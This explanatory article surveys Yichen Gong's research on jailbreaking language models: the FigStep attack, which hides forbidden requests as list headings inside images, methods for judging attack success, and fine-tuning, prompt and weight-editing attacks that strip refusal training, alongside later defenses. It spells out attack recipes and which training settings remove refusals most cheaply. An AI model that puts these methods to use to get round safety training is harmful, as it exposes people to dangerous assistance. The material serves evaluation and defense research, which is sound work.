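# Yichen Gong's research on jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks against the safety training of language models

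## Yichen Gong's papers and how they score an attack

Yichen Gong is a computer scientist who studies how the safety training of language models fails. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, some of it dangerous. Their developers then train them to refuse requests for help with things like crime and violence. As a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Gong co-wrote three papers that test this training and how researchers measure its failures.

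*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) showed that vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, often answer a forbidden request when it is written in an image. The paper came out as a preprint in November 2023 and at the AAAI conference in 2025. Gong is its first author, and Delong Ran contributed equally. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from June 2024, compared the methods researchers use to decide whether an attack worked. Ran leads that paper, and Gong is third author. *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the NDSS security symposium of February 2025, measured how well a model's refusals survive when someone retrains or edits the model. Ran, Tianshuo Cong and Anyu Wang are on all three papers, and Xiaoyun Wang is on the two that Gong leads.

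Gong's personal page lists a first degree in software engineering from Beihang University (2014 to 2018) and a doctorate from Tsinghua in June 2025. Gong then worked at Ant Group on agents that operate graphical interfaces, and has built AI agents at LiblibAI since March 2026. Gong's later publications are also about agents, with two technical reports, from 2025 and 2026, on UI-Venus, which works from screenshots. The page also lists a 2024 workshop paper that tested whether marks used to prove ownership of a model survive when it is merged with another. It found that fingerprints survived but watermarks did not. Other researchers share Gong's name, and the *Yichen Gong* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes papers from 2017 to 2022 on reading comprehension, game playing and speech recognition, and one from 2024 on grey systems. None of these is on Gong's own list, and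 Gong was still an undergraduate when the earliest appeared.

Gong's public positions are those stated in the joint papers. The strongest is at the end of FigStep, where Gong and colleagues call it "dangerous and irresponsible" to release vision-language models without strict cross-modal alignment, meaning safety training that covers images as well as text. They sent their results to OpenAI and the developers of three open models before submitting the paper. The NDSS paper ends with a milder conclusion, that current defenses do not keep models aligned.

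### What the attacks are up against

Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers mostly do it by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's preferences between answers. In the NDSS paper, Gong and colleagues stress that alignment leaves the harmful knowledge in place and only teaches the model not to respond. Attacks therefore take little effort, because the attacker only has to undo the refusal training and doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

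A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its training taught it to refuse. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. FigStep formally defines a jailbreak as a rewritten request that makes a helpful answer more likely than the plain request does. The NDSS paper uses the term "safety misalignment" for breaking alignment by changing the model, or the system prompt that its developer places before every conversation. The paper rates misalignment as the greater danger because the model then answers plain harmful requests, though an attacker needs more access to bring it about.

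| Access | What the attacker controls | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | The input, and sometimes settings such as the randomness of answers | Filter inputs and outputs; retrain the model |
| Fine-tuning service | The training examples, but not the training method or the preset system prompt | Screen the examples; restore refusals afterwards |
| Open weights | The system prompt, the training method and the weights themselves | Nothing after release |

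FigStep assumes the weakest of these attackers, an ordinary user who sends one message and reads one reply. The NDSS paper covers the other two. The last row of the table matters most for policy, because a developer who publishes weights has to build in every protection before release.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Studies of both kinds of attack report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests that draw a harmful answer. Ran and colleagues write it as

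$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} E(x, y_x)$$

where $D$ is a set of forbidden questions, $y_x$ is the answer that the attack obtained to question $x$, and $E$ is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Ideally $E$ would be an oracle that always knows whether the answer fulfills the forbidden intent in a harmful way. Nobody has one, so every published ASR describes the judge as well as the attack.

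JailbreakEval reviews nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and finds no agreement on which judge to use. It sorts the judges into four kinds.

Human judges come closest to the oracle, and researchers often treat their verdicts as the truth. They check each answer against written rules, usually in a small team so that one person's bias doesn't decide the result. Human judging is slow and expensive (one group paid its annotators $27.50 an hour), and by spring 2024 it had fallen to third among the most used methods.

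String matching, the second most common method with 23.1% of uses, takes almost no compute. A script searches for stock refusals such as "I am sorry" and records a success if it finds none. Each study uses its own list of phrases, and the script wrongly records a success when a refusal uses words that are not on the list or when an answer is merely useless. CogVLM, one of the models in FigStep, often replied to plain text questions that the image contained no such information. Gong's reviewers counted those replies as harmless, but string matching would most likely have counted them as successful attacks.

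Chat models had become the most common judges by then. A researcher gives GPT-4 or a similar model the question, the answer and instructions, and asks for a verdict. The instructions differ from paper to paper, and the company behind a closed model can update it between studies. Open models such as Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to classify safety risks, avoid the problem of updates because anyone can run a fixed copy.

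Text classifiers return a label or a score without needing a prompt. Commercial ones, such as OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective, detect overtly harmful language, so they may miss calmly worded instructions for something terrible. Research groups have also trained open classifiers on human-labelled answers, in one case 6,160 of them. It is uncertain how well these classifiers work on other kinds of answer.

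Ran and colleagues doubt that any automated judge could suit every setting, so they built a toolkit, JailbreakEval, instead of proposing a single judge. It takes a file of questions and answers and runs the judges the user selects, individually or as a vote. For each judge, it reports the resulting success rate, the share of answers processed, and the time and tokens used. If the file includes human labels, it also reports how closely each judge agrees with them.

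### Twenty judges on the same answers

The team then tested 20 judges, 11 of them string matchers, on 5,000 attempts that people had already labelled. It also tested a vote of the five best judges. The attempts came from 2,000 pairs of answers in Safe-RLHF and 1,000 entries in JAILJUDGE. Recall is the share of truly harmful answers that a judge catches, and precision is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. The table shows a selection of the results. Its fourth column of figures is calculated from the published ones, as explained below.

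| Judge | Accuracy, Safe-RLHF | Recall | Precision | ASR it would report (calculated) | Accuracy, JAILJUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matcher with the lowest recall | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.00 | about 0% | 0.70 |
| String matcher with near-perfect recall | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 97% | 0.74 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 6% | 0.68 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 38% | 0.84 |
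| OpenAI chat model, best prompt | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 43% | 0.90 |
| BeaverTails classifier | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 54% | 0.82 |
| Vote of five judges | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 43% | 0.86 |

Ran and colleagues give the range of accuracy as 0.47 to 0.90 in their text, but their results table goes down to 0.42. The lowest score belongs to a judge that calls almost nothing harmful and so is right only about the harmless answers. About 42% of the Safe-RLHF answers must therefore be harmless and 58% harmful. The ASR measured with a judge is the true share of harmful answers, times the judge's recall, divided by its precision. For the string matcher, which has near-perfect recall, this gives 0.58 × 0.99 / 0.59, or about 97%. For the moderation service it gives 0.58 × 0.09 / 0.93, or about 6%. The same set of answers, 58% of them harmful, would therefore be reported as a near-total success or a failure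 for the attack, depending on which of these judges a paper used.

Accuracy alone can hide a judge's failure to detect harm. About 31% of the JAILJUDGE answers are harmful (again a calculation), so a judge that labels every answer harmless would be right about 69% of the time. The moderation service has an accuracy of 0.68 on these answers, with a recall of 0.03.

The ranking of the better judges also changes with the dataset. The BeaverTails classifier leads on Safe-RLHF but catches only 58% of the harmful answers on JAILJUDGE. BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF share several authors, so Safe-RLHF probably resembles the classifier's training data. Voting among the judges did worse than the best single judge, and Ran and colleagues suspect the weaker voters are the reason. They describe the gap as slight, but on Safe-RLHF it is eight points.

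One response is to use the same judge for every attack, as the benchmark JailbreakBench did with Llama Guard. Comparisons between attacks are then fair if the judge errs equally on all of them. Ran and colleagues are not convinced that it does. Their worry seems reasonable, because attacks change the form of the answers as well as their content, and some forms are harder to classify than others.

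### The same problem in Gong's own results

For FigStep, Gong and colleagues did not trust automated judges, so they read 66,000 answers themselves. They also ran a check on 50 questions with an AI judge from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. By human judgment, the attack succeeded on 92% of the questions with LLaVA, 90% with MiniGPT4 and 82% with CogVLM, which are all open vision-language models. The AI judge's figures were 72%, 72% and 64%. When the same questions were entered as plain text, the rates were 32%, 18% and 10% by human judgment and 18%, 12% and 8% by the AI judge. By both measures, the image version works far better than plain text, and that conclusion seems reliable for these models. The image version's exact success rate is less certain, because the two measures differ by 18 to 20 points. Some of the smaller FigStep experiments, including one with handwritten text,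 use the AI judge's figures as their baseline, so their results should be compared with the 72% rather than the 92%.

Gong and colleagues print one of the disagreements between the human reviewers and the AI judge. Asked to draft a legal contract without supervision, LLaVA replied with general steps for writing one, including advice to consult a lawyer. The human reviewers recorded a successful jailbreak, since tailored legal advice is one of the ten forbidden topics in the test set. The AI judge recorded a failure, which Gong and colleagues call an error. One could side with the AI judge, because the answer contains no contract and little that a reader could not find in a library. At least some of the gap between the human and AI scores therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as harm, which more careful reading would not resolve.

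FigStep tries each question five times and counts it as a success if any answer is prohibited. This is a fair model of a patient attacker, but it raises the success rates. With one try, the rate for LLaVA was already 82%, while MiniGPT4 and CogVLM reached at most about 60%. The rule also amplifies the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would count almost 10% of questions with five harmless answers as successes.

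In the NDSS paper the volume of experiments forced the opposite choice. Gong and colleagues scored nearly everything with the HarmBench classifier, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to flag harmful answers, on 50 questions from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. They checked it against people on three models before any attack:

| Unmodified model | Classifier, 50 questions | People, 50 questions | Classifier, all 346 questions |
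|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Beaver | 40% | 44% | 33.5% |
| Mistral | 64% | 76% | 78% |

The classifier agrees with people on Llama 2, which gave almost no harmful answers, but misses the equivalent of six harmful answers out of 50 on Mistral. For Mistral, the choice of questions moves the score about as far as the choice of judge. This is unsurprising, because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way at this level. Gong and colleagues take the comparison as support for their method. It does support the method for large effects, but less strongly for small differences between attacks on Mistral. A model that starts at 64% can get 36 points worse, compared with only 24 for one that starts at 76%, so part of a measured increase could be harm that the classifier missed at the outset.

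### Newer judges and a stricter definition

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difficulty of judging jailbreaks to "jailbreak noise", the irrelevant material that an attack brings into an answer. Their judge splits the answer into pieces and selects those relevant to the original question. Two further model calls score the selection for relevance and conciseness, and the cycle repeats until the score stops improving or it reaches a set limit. A final call judges the remaining text. The test set holds 330 human-labelled answers from GPT-4o mini and excludes explicit refusals, which are easier to judge. JailMeter judged 97.27% of the answers correctly. A small model trained to imitate the procedure in one pass reached 95.15%, and eight existing judges scored between 29% and 81%.

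Those percentages need the same care as the ones in JailbreakEval. The published recall figures imply that 73 of the 330 answers, or 22%, were real successes, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 77.88%. One of the eight judges, which combines a keyword filter with Llama Guard, got exactly that score and caught no successes. Another also caught none and scored 70.59%. The judge that scored 29%, from a 2025 benchmark called JailbreakRadar, caught nearly every success but also counted most other cooperative answers as successes.

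The HarmBench classifier from the NDSS paper is among the eight. It caught 85% of the successes, but human labels confirmed only 53% of the answers it flagged, so it would have reported an ASR of about 35% where the human labels give 22%. The same classifier flagged less harm than human reviewers did in Gong's experiments, but it flags more here, most likely because the two studies define success differently. Huang and colleagues count a success only when the model has understood the malicious intent and given a complete, clear answer to the original question. Gong's reviewers counted answers that broke a usage policy, and the contract advice might well fail the stricter test.

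JailMeter's lead partly reflects this too, since the same team wrote the definition, labelled the answers by it and designed the judge to apply it, while the other judges were mostly built for other purposes. Still, when Huang and colleagues used the small version of JailMeter to re-score 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, several scored well below their published rates under the stricter reading. These tended to be attacks that reword or break up the question so much that the model answers willingly but doesn't address the original question.

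Two projects from 2025 took different approaches. GuidedBench gives the judge a written guideline for each question. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse questions in subjects such as mathematics, where anyone can check whether a jailbroken answer is correct. Huang and colleagues object that fixed guidelines work poorly for open-ended questions and that mathematics may not resemble real malicious requests. Their own judge handles only text-only attacks and leaves attacks through images for later work, which limits its use for Gong's research.

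## Testing whether refusals hold when the request is in an image

A vision-language model has three main parts. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model reads the result along with the user's text and writes an answer. Developers usually start from a finished language model, often one that has already had safety training, and then train some of the parts together on tasks such as answering questions about pictures and reading the text in them.

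The developers of the three open model families that Gong tested trained different parts of them. MiniGPT4's developers trained only the connector, while LLaVA's also updated the language model. CogVLM's developers trained the connector and a set of extra image-processing modules inside each layer of the language model. Gong and colleagues argue that nobody had aligned the assembled systems for safety. The joint training teaches the model that a picture of a sentence means the same as the sentence, but not to refuse a request in an image that it would refuse as text. In their words, the image vectors are "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the text.

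The cross-modal alignment gap is the failure of text-based safety training to cover the same content when it appears in an image. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from vision-language models, links this gap to "mismatched generalization", a 2023 term for safety training that covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle.

### FigStep and its headline result

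FigStep is an attack that takes very little computing. It rewords a forbidden question as the heading of an empty list, turns the list into a picture, and pairs the picture with a harmless text prompt to fill in the list. Gong and colleagues expected this to work because the models can read and follow text in pictures, their safety training wouldn't cover that text, and a model completing a list may be less likely to refuse than one answering a question.

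To test it, they built SafeBench, a set of 500 questions on ten topics from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 wrote 50 questions per topic, and the team checked them by hand. Humans scored the results below, with five attempts per question.

| Model (language model inside) | ASR, plain text | ASR, FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna-1.5 7B) | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna-1.5 13B) | 45.4% | 88.2% |
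| MiniGPT4 (Llama 2 7B) | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT4 (Vicuna 7B) | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT4 (Vicuna 13B) | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The rise averages almost 38 points but differs widely between models. MiniGPT4 with the larger Vicuna model already answered most forbidden questions in text, so FigStep had few refusals to get around. CogVLM shows the biggest rise, but it started low more because it understood text-only questions poorly than because it refused them. Without CogVLM, the average rises about 30 points, from 52.1% to 81.6%.

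MiniGPT4 with Llama 2 is the most informative case, because Llama 2 had the strictest safety training of the language models involved. The baseline of 23.8% makes that training look weaker than it was. Three of the ten topics are legal, financial and health advice, and one of the health questions asks whether a headache is a sign of a brain tumor. Many people would not call an answer to that harmful. The model answered 67.3% of the questions on these three topics in plain text, which accounts for about 20 of the 23.8 points. On the other seven topics, which include malware, fraud and physical harm, the ASR was 5.14% with plain text and 76.86% with FigStep, so leaving out the most debatable questions strengthens the result.

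The five-attempt rule doesn't explain it either, because on a 50-question sample of SafeBench even single attempts succeeded far more often than plain text did. (From here on, LLaVA means the 13B version and MiniGPT4 the one with Llama 2.)

FigStep also did better than attacks that took far more work. Gong and colleagues picked 150 questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware that MiniGPT4 had not answered when asked in plain text. FigStep succeeded on 82%, 38% and 86% of them respectively. The best of five text-only jailbreaks reached 52%, 22% and 54%, and GCG, which uses about 128,000 queries to search for an effective string of characters, never got above 10%.

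### How much of the effect comes from the image

To find out which part of the attack mattered, the team took it apart and ran the pieces on the 50-question sample.

| Form of the request | LLaVA | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, as text | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| List heading only, as text | 16% | 28% | 0% |
| Heading and list-filling task, all as text | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Picture of the list, no text prompt | 4% | 34% | 0% |
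| Plain question in a picture, with a prompt to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The all-text version of the list task contains the same information as FigStep. Moving the forbidden part into an image adds 32 points on LLaVA and 60 on MiniGPT4, which is good evidence that the image matters. It adds 82 on CogVLM, but that model handles text-only prompts so badly that its result is weak evidence about refusals.

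Putting a question in an image is not enough by itself to get a prohibited answer, though. LLaVA gave prohibited answers to 32% of plain questions in text, but to none of the same questions in images. Gong and colleagues suggest that a direct question is more likely to trigger the safety training, even when the wording around it is harmless. If they are right, some of LLaVA's refusal training carries over to images, and the gap is smaller than the paper's conclusion implies. But LLaVA may have given muddled replies instead of refusals, and the success rates don't distinguish between the two.

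The team also examined the vectors the models use to encode requests. They put harmless and forbidden questions on three topics into three formats (plain text, the all-text list task and FigStep) and plotted the vectors from the last layer in two dimensions. For LLaVA and MiniGPT4, the harmless and forbidden requests formed separate groups when they came as text and overlapped when they came as images. This fits the proposed explanation, since a model that encodes both kinds of request alike has little basis for refusing only the forbidden ones.

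CogVLM is again the exception. In the extended version of the paper, its harmless and forbidden requests overlap in every format, perhaps because its image and text modules are so closely coupled. In the shorter AAAI version, Gong and colleagues write instead that CogVLM follows the same pattern as the others. The two accounts conflict, and the extended version is more specific. The plots are suggestive at best, because t-SNE, the method that flattens the vectors, distorts distances. Two groups can overlap in a plot and still be separable in the full vectors.

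*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested this more directly, using 972 harmful requests, each with a text version and a version combining text and image. Four open models' refusal rates were 31.6 points lower on average for the image versions. Two closed models also refused these less often, with a drop of 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22 for Gemini 3 Flash. Two AI judges agreed that at least 97% of the pairs expressed the same intent, so it is unlikely that the refusal rates fell because the image versions were vaguer.

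Zhang and colleagues then located a boundary in the open models' representations. The models usually refuse inputs on one side of it. Harmful text fell on that side, but most harmful image inputs did not. When the researchers pushed image inputs across the boundary, the models began to refuse them, even harmless ones. The refusal mechanism learned from text therefore still works with images, but harmful images mostly don't trigger it.

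This diagnosis is more hopeful than Gong's, because a developer would only have to reconnect an existing mechanism. Two other papers support it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that a refusal signal learned from text produced a 59.4% gain in Qwen3-VL's refusals of video jailbreaks, with no retraining. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding such a signal increased refusals of risky image inputs, though it generally increased refusals of harmless ones too.

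### Evidence that images are not always the weaker channel

The largest comparison of typed and image-based requests seems to contradict FigStep. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on the same harmful instructions, given as typed text and as text in an image, and collected 261,120 answers. The instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time when typed and 40.6% when shown in an image. Some of the difference came from models misreading the images, but excluding those cases still left rates of 50.9% and 42.3%. The framing of the request, for example as a story or an academic exercise, mattered much more. The most and least effective framings differed by over 40 percentage points.

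The conflict is smaller than it looks. Every typed instruction in this benchmark had a jailbreak framing and a picture, so the comparison doesn't measure how models treat a plain typed request. The result also agrees with part of Gong's experiment, where a plain question in a picture did worse than a typed one on two of three models. Putting words into an image doesn't generally get around safety training. FigStep seems to have worked because it combined the image with a task that invited completion, and the models were unprepared for that combination.

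Results also depend on the model for prompt injection, a related attack that places instructions in material a model processes for someone else. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that typed injections were about five times as effective as those in images on GPT-4o and about twice as effective on Claude, with little difference on Qwen3-VL and Mistral.

It is also unclear what makes an attack image effective. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested FigStep and three other families of image attack on five models, using 313 harmful requests. The bare request rarely worked on most of the models, with or without an unrelated picture, while the attack images worked far more often. A bare request lacks both the attack's wording and its picture, so this comparison can't show how much the image contributes.

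Chen and colleagues then varied the images while keeping the harmful instruction the same. They could tie only one effect to a single measured property. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate fell by about 12 points when the scenes in the picture no longer related to the request. On Gemma 3 4B, the success rates for two versions of another attack's image that differed in padding and borders were 19 points apart, although each request was tried only once. An evaluator who redraws an attack image slightly may therefore get a noticeably different score.

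### The defenses Gong tested

Gong and colleagues tried three defenses on the 50-question sample and judged all of them ineffective.

One defense was to extract the text from the image and pass it to a classifier. The text-recognition tool succeeded on 89% of the images, but Llama 2, as the classifier, flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30%, so most of the failures came from the classifiers. The moderation service had also performed badly in JailbreakEval. SafeBench probably made the classifiers look somewhat worse than they were, because it includes requests for financial advice, which a filter for toxic language isn't designed to flag.

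The second defense used the system prompt to warn the model to check images for harmful text and refuse to help with it. The third added random noise to the image.

| Defense | LLaVA | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 92% | 80% | 64% |
| Noise in the image | 92% | 86% | 76% |

The warning helped somewhat on two models. Noise did almost nothing, and its reductions of four and six points equal two and three questions out of 50, which could be chance. With noise, each model also gave one or two fewer correct answers on thirty ordinary questions about pictures.

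The AAAI version gives the warning's results as 68%, 64% and 48%, and attributes them to an altered version of the attack. According to the extended version, however, these are the AI judge's scores for ordinary FigStep with the warning in place. Compared with the same judge's scores without a defense, the warning lowered the ASR by 4 to 16 points. Comparing the AAAI figures with the human scores in the table would make the reduction look like 24 to 34 points.

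OpenAI's models already had a text-recognition check when Gong's team tested them. FigStep succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4V and 48% on GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 28% for plain text. Altered versions of the attack raised its success rates to 70% and 62%, respectively. The team concluded that external tools may be only a temporary fix while the underlying gap remains.

The experiments did not test two obvious defenses. One is an output filter, which reads the model's answer, and that is ordinary text even when the request is in an image. The other is safety training on images, which would address the gap itself. The experiments therefore show only that three lightweight defenses failed on the models of 2023 and 2024.

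### How newer models and defenses score

By late 2025, FigStep rarely worked on the best-protected closed models. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured an attack success rate of 4.2% on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 15.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rates were higher on five open models, ranging from 28.3% on Gemma 3 to 51.3% on GLM-4.1V.

The fall from 82.5% to these figures is not a measure of progress. Jia and colleagues also ran FigStep on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and got 15.5%, while Gong's team had measured 84% and 88% on the model's two sizes. Different questions and different scoring must explain most of that difference. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful, does what the user asked and contains enough detail. An older model that complies but writes answers with little detail can fail the last condition, which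 may be why LLaVA-1.5 appears safer than much newer open models.

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used FigStep as a baseline for their own attacks. They took requests from HarmBench and scored the results by a majority vote of three AI judges, resolving disagreements in favor of the lower score.

| Model | ASR, one attempt | ASR, best of five |
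|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0% | 49.1% |

A simple attack from 2023 still got harmful answers to almost half the requests on two of six recent models. The larger Qwen model gave harmful answers much more often than the smaller one, so greater size didn't protect against the attack here. The table doesn't include rates for the same requests in plain text, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining weakness comes from putting the request in an image.

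Researchers have since tested some of the defenses that Gong's team left out. Jia and colleagues measured an ASR of 9.7% for FigStep on GPT-4o without a defense, and three output filters reduced it to 4.6%, 8.5% and 9.1%. The most effective defense in that test, AdaShield-S, adds a safety prompt to the input and reduced the ASR to 1.3%. That prompt resembles the warning that did little for LLaVA, so newer models may follow such warnings better. Azulay and colleagues had more success with an output filter, a small classifier that flagged most of the harmful answers produced by one of their own image attacks and rarely flagged refusals. Output filters vary in effectiveness, so a developer would need to test a particular one against the attacks that matter.

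Another approach adds harmless content to inputs that look risky. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), this reduced FigStep's success rate from 28.0% to 10.5% on Qwen3-VL-2B and from 17.5% to 5.8% on Kimi-VL-A3B. Each model lost 0.3 points on ordinary tasks. Jia and colleagues had measured a success rate of 39.9% on Kimi-VL-A3B without a defense, more than twice the 17.5% measured here, so a defense's score is hard to interpret without the undefended score from the same test.

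Safety training on images has the best results so far. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard, a dataset of safe and unsafe examples that combine images and text, and FigStep's success rate fell from 15.5% to zero. MMAligner's retraining method moves harmful image inputs back across the refusal boundary, which raised the average refusal rate for such inputs to 99% on four open models while reducing ordinary performance by less than 2%. Zhang and colleagues note that this protection has a further advantage for open models because it is part of the model itself, whereas anyone who has the weights can switch off an external filter.

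## Testing whether refusals survive changes to the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can keep training it, and in October 2023 two groups showed that a little training can remove its refusals. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open chat models on 100 harmful questions with answers. The models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 forbidden test questions before fine-tuning and at least 98% afterwards. The test questions covered three topics that were not in the training data. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by less than three points.

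*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Harmless training data also weakened refusals, though less. Fine-tuning on a common set of everyday instructions raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

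These studies used different data, training methods and scoring, so their numbers are hard to compare. When Gong and colleagues reused Yang's 100 examples for the NDSS paper, fully fine-tuning the 7B version of Llama 2 gave an ASR of 61.3%, while Yang and colleagues had reported 98.5% for the same model. Yang's team counted answers that weren't refusals, whereas Gong's team used a classifier to detect harmful content. The test questions and training settings also differed. The NDSS paper's main contribution is to evaluate several attacks with the same test.

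### One test for every attack

Gong and colleagues chose three models with about seven billion weights each, whose developers had aligned them in different ways. Llama-2-chat had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Beaver had only RLHF, and Mistral had only supervised fine-tuning, with no special emphasis on safety. The team measured harm as the attack success rate on 50 StrongREJECT questions, normally without a system prompt. They measured utility as the average accuracy on three benchmarks covering sentence completion, general questions and elementary science. For most attacks, they made three altered copies of each model and averaged the results.

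They also combined harm and utility in a misalignment score, with both quantities in percent:

$$\text{score} = \text{ASR}^{0.3} \times \text{accuracy}^{0.7}$$

Unmodified Llama has an ASR of 2.0% and an accuracy of 68.5%, so its score is 1.231 × 19.27, or 23.7. After LoRA training on ten harmful examples, its ASR is 90.7% and its accuracy is 67.6%, so its score rises to 3.866 × 19.10, or 73.8. Almost all of the increase comes from the ASR.

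| Model | ASR before | Accuracy before | Score before | ASR after | Accuracy after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.0% | 68.5% | 23.7 | 90.7% | 67.6% | 73.8 |
| Beaver | 40.0% | 65.5% | 56.5 | 78.7% | 70.1% | 72.6 |
| Mistral | 64.0% | 74.1% | 70.9 | 88.7% | 74.4% | 78.4 |

Most of the paper's tables give only the changes from the baselines. Mistral's ASR after this attack appears there as +24.7 and Llama's as +88.7, so the attack seems much less effective on Mistral, although the two models end up almost equally harmful. The score also means little without its baseline, because unmodified Mistral already scores 70.9, nearly as much as Llama after a successful attack.

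The score also changes sharply near zero. Llama's ASR of 2% is one answer out of 50, so an attack that happened to remove that answer would lower the score from 23.7 to 0. The ASR and the accuracy are easier to interpret separately.

All three models were vulnerable. Llama started out much stricter, but this gave it no lasting advantage. The test can't show which alignment method holds up best, because it includes only one model per method and the models also differ in other ways.

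### Changing the system prompt or editing the weights

The easiest attack is to remove the developer's system prompt or replace it with a malicious one. Three published malicious prompts lowered Llama's attack success rate from 2% to 0% and changed Beaver's by about five points at most. They raised Mistral's by 5, 9 and 26 points, in the last case to 90%. Gong and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that malicious system prompts "can not induce misalignment", which is too strong for Mistral. Changing the prompt seems to matter most when the model's safety training is weak.

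Researchers developed model editing to correct particular facts by finding where a model stores an association and changing those weights directly. Gong and colleagues used two editing methods to replace the models' original replies to harmful questions with harmful ones. This worked on Llama but largely failed on Beaver and Mistral, and it often reduced their accuracy.

### What made fine-tuning stronger or weaker

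Supervised fine-tuning was the strongest attack, but its effect depended on the data. Yang's set includes questions about legal, financial and health matters, and the classifier flagged unmodified Llama's answers to 45% of the set's questions as harmful. The figure was 2% for a second set, drawn from questions people had written to provoke harmful answers. Fine-tuning with LoRA on ten examples from Yang's set raised Llama's ASR by 6 points, while ten from the second set raised it by almost 89. Ten examples from Yang's set that all three models had refused raised it by 47 points on average, though the three runs varied widely. Presumably, fine-tuning on questions a model already answers does little to weaken its refusals.

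The effect of the number of examples depended on the training method. When the team retrained all of Llama's weights on the second set, 100 examples produced an ASR of 87.3% and ten produced 43.3%. With LoRA, ten examples worked as well as 100. Large sets worked across a wider range of training settings, while small sets had less predictable effects on utility.

Training on one topic weakened refusals on others. Ten examples about a single topic, such as hate speech, raised Llama's ASR by 55 to 75 points overall and by 53 to 68 points on test questions about other topics. So a fine-tuning service that screened only for the most dangerous subjects would not protect the refusals on those subjects. Gong and colleagues conclude that single-topic data is less effective than mixed data. The Llama results clearly support this, but on Mistral two of the three single-topic sets were slightly more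 effective than the mixed one.

The training method also made a large difference. LoRA and a close variant, AdaLoRA, trained fewer than 0.5% as many weights as full fine-tuning but often matched or beat it. Prompt-tuning, which learns only a short series of vectors placed before the input, was much weaker. With the second set's 100 examples, it raised Llama's ASR by 45 points, compared with 86 for LoRA.

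The paper's conclusion describes the attacks as having "low sensitivity to hyperparameter settings", but the slides by Gong and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as sensitive to them. The results support the slides, since overly aggressive LoRA training severely damaged Llama's utility and could bring the attack success rate close to zero. An evaluator who tried only one such setting could wrongly conclude that the model was robust to the attack, when the training had actually broken it.

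Testing each attack separately can also understate the danger. A malicious system prompt had no effect on Llama by itself, and training on ten examples from Yang's set had little. When the team used that prompt during both training and testing, the same ten examples raised the ASR to 85%.

### An attack without harmful answers

The Self-Supervised Representation Attack (SSRA), which Gong and colleagues introduced in the NDSS paper, needs only questions, whereas supervised fine-tuning normally also requires the attacker to find or generate answers for the model to imitate. SSRA relies on a difference in how a language model usually represents harmful and harmless typed instructions, which FigStep's plots had suggested.

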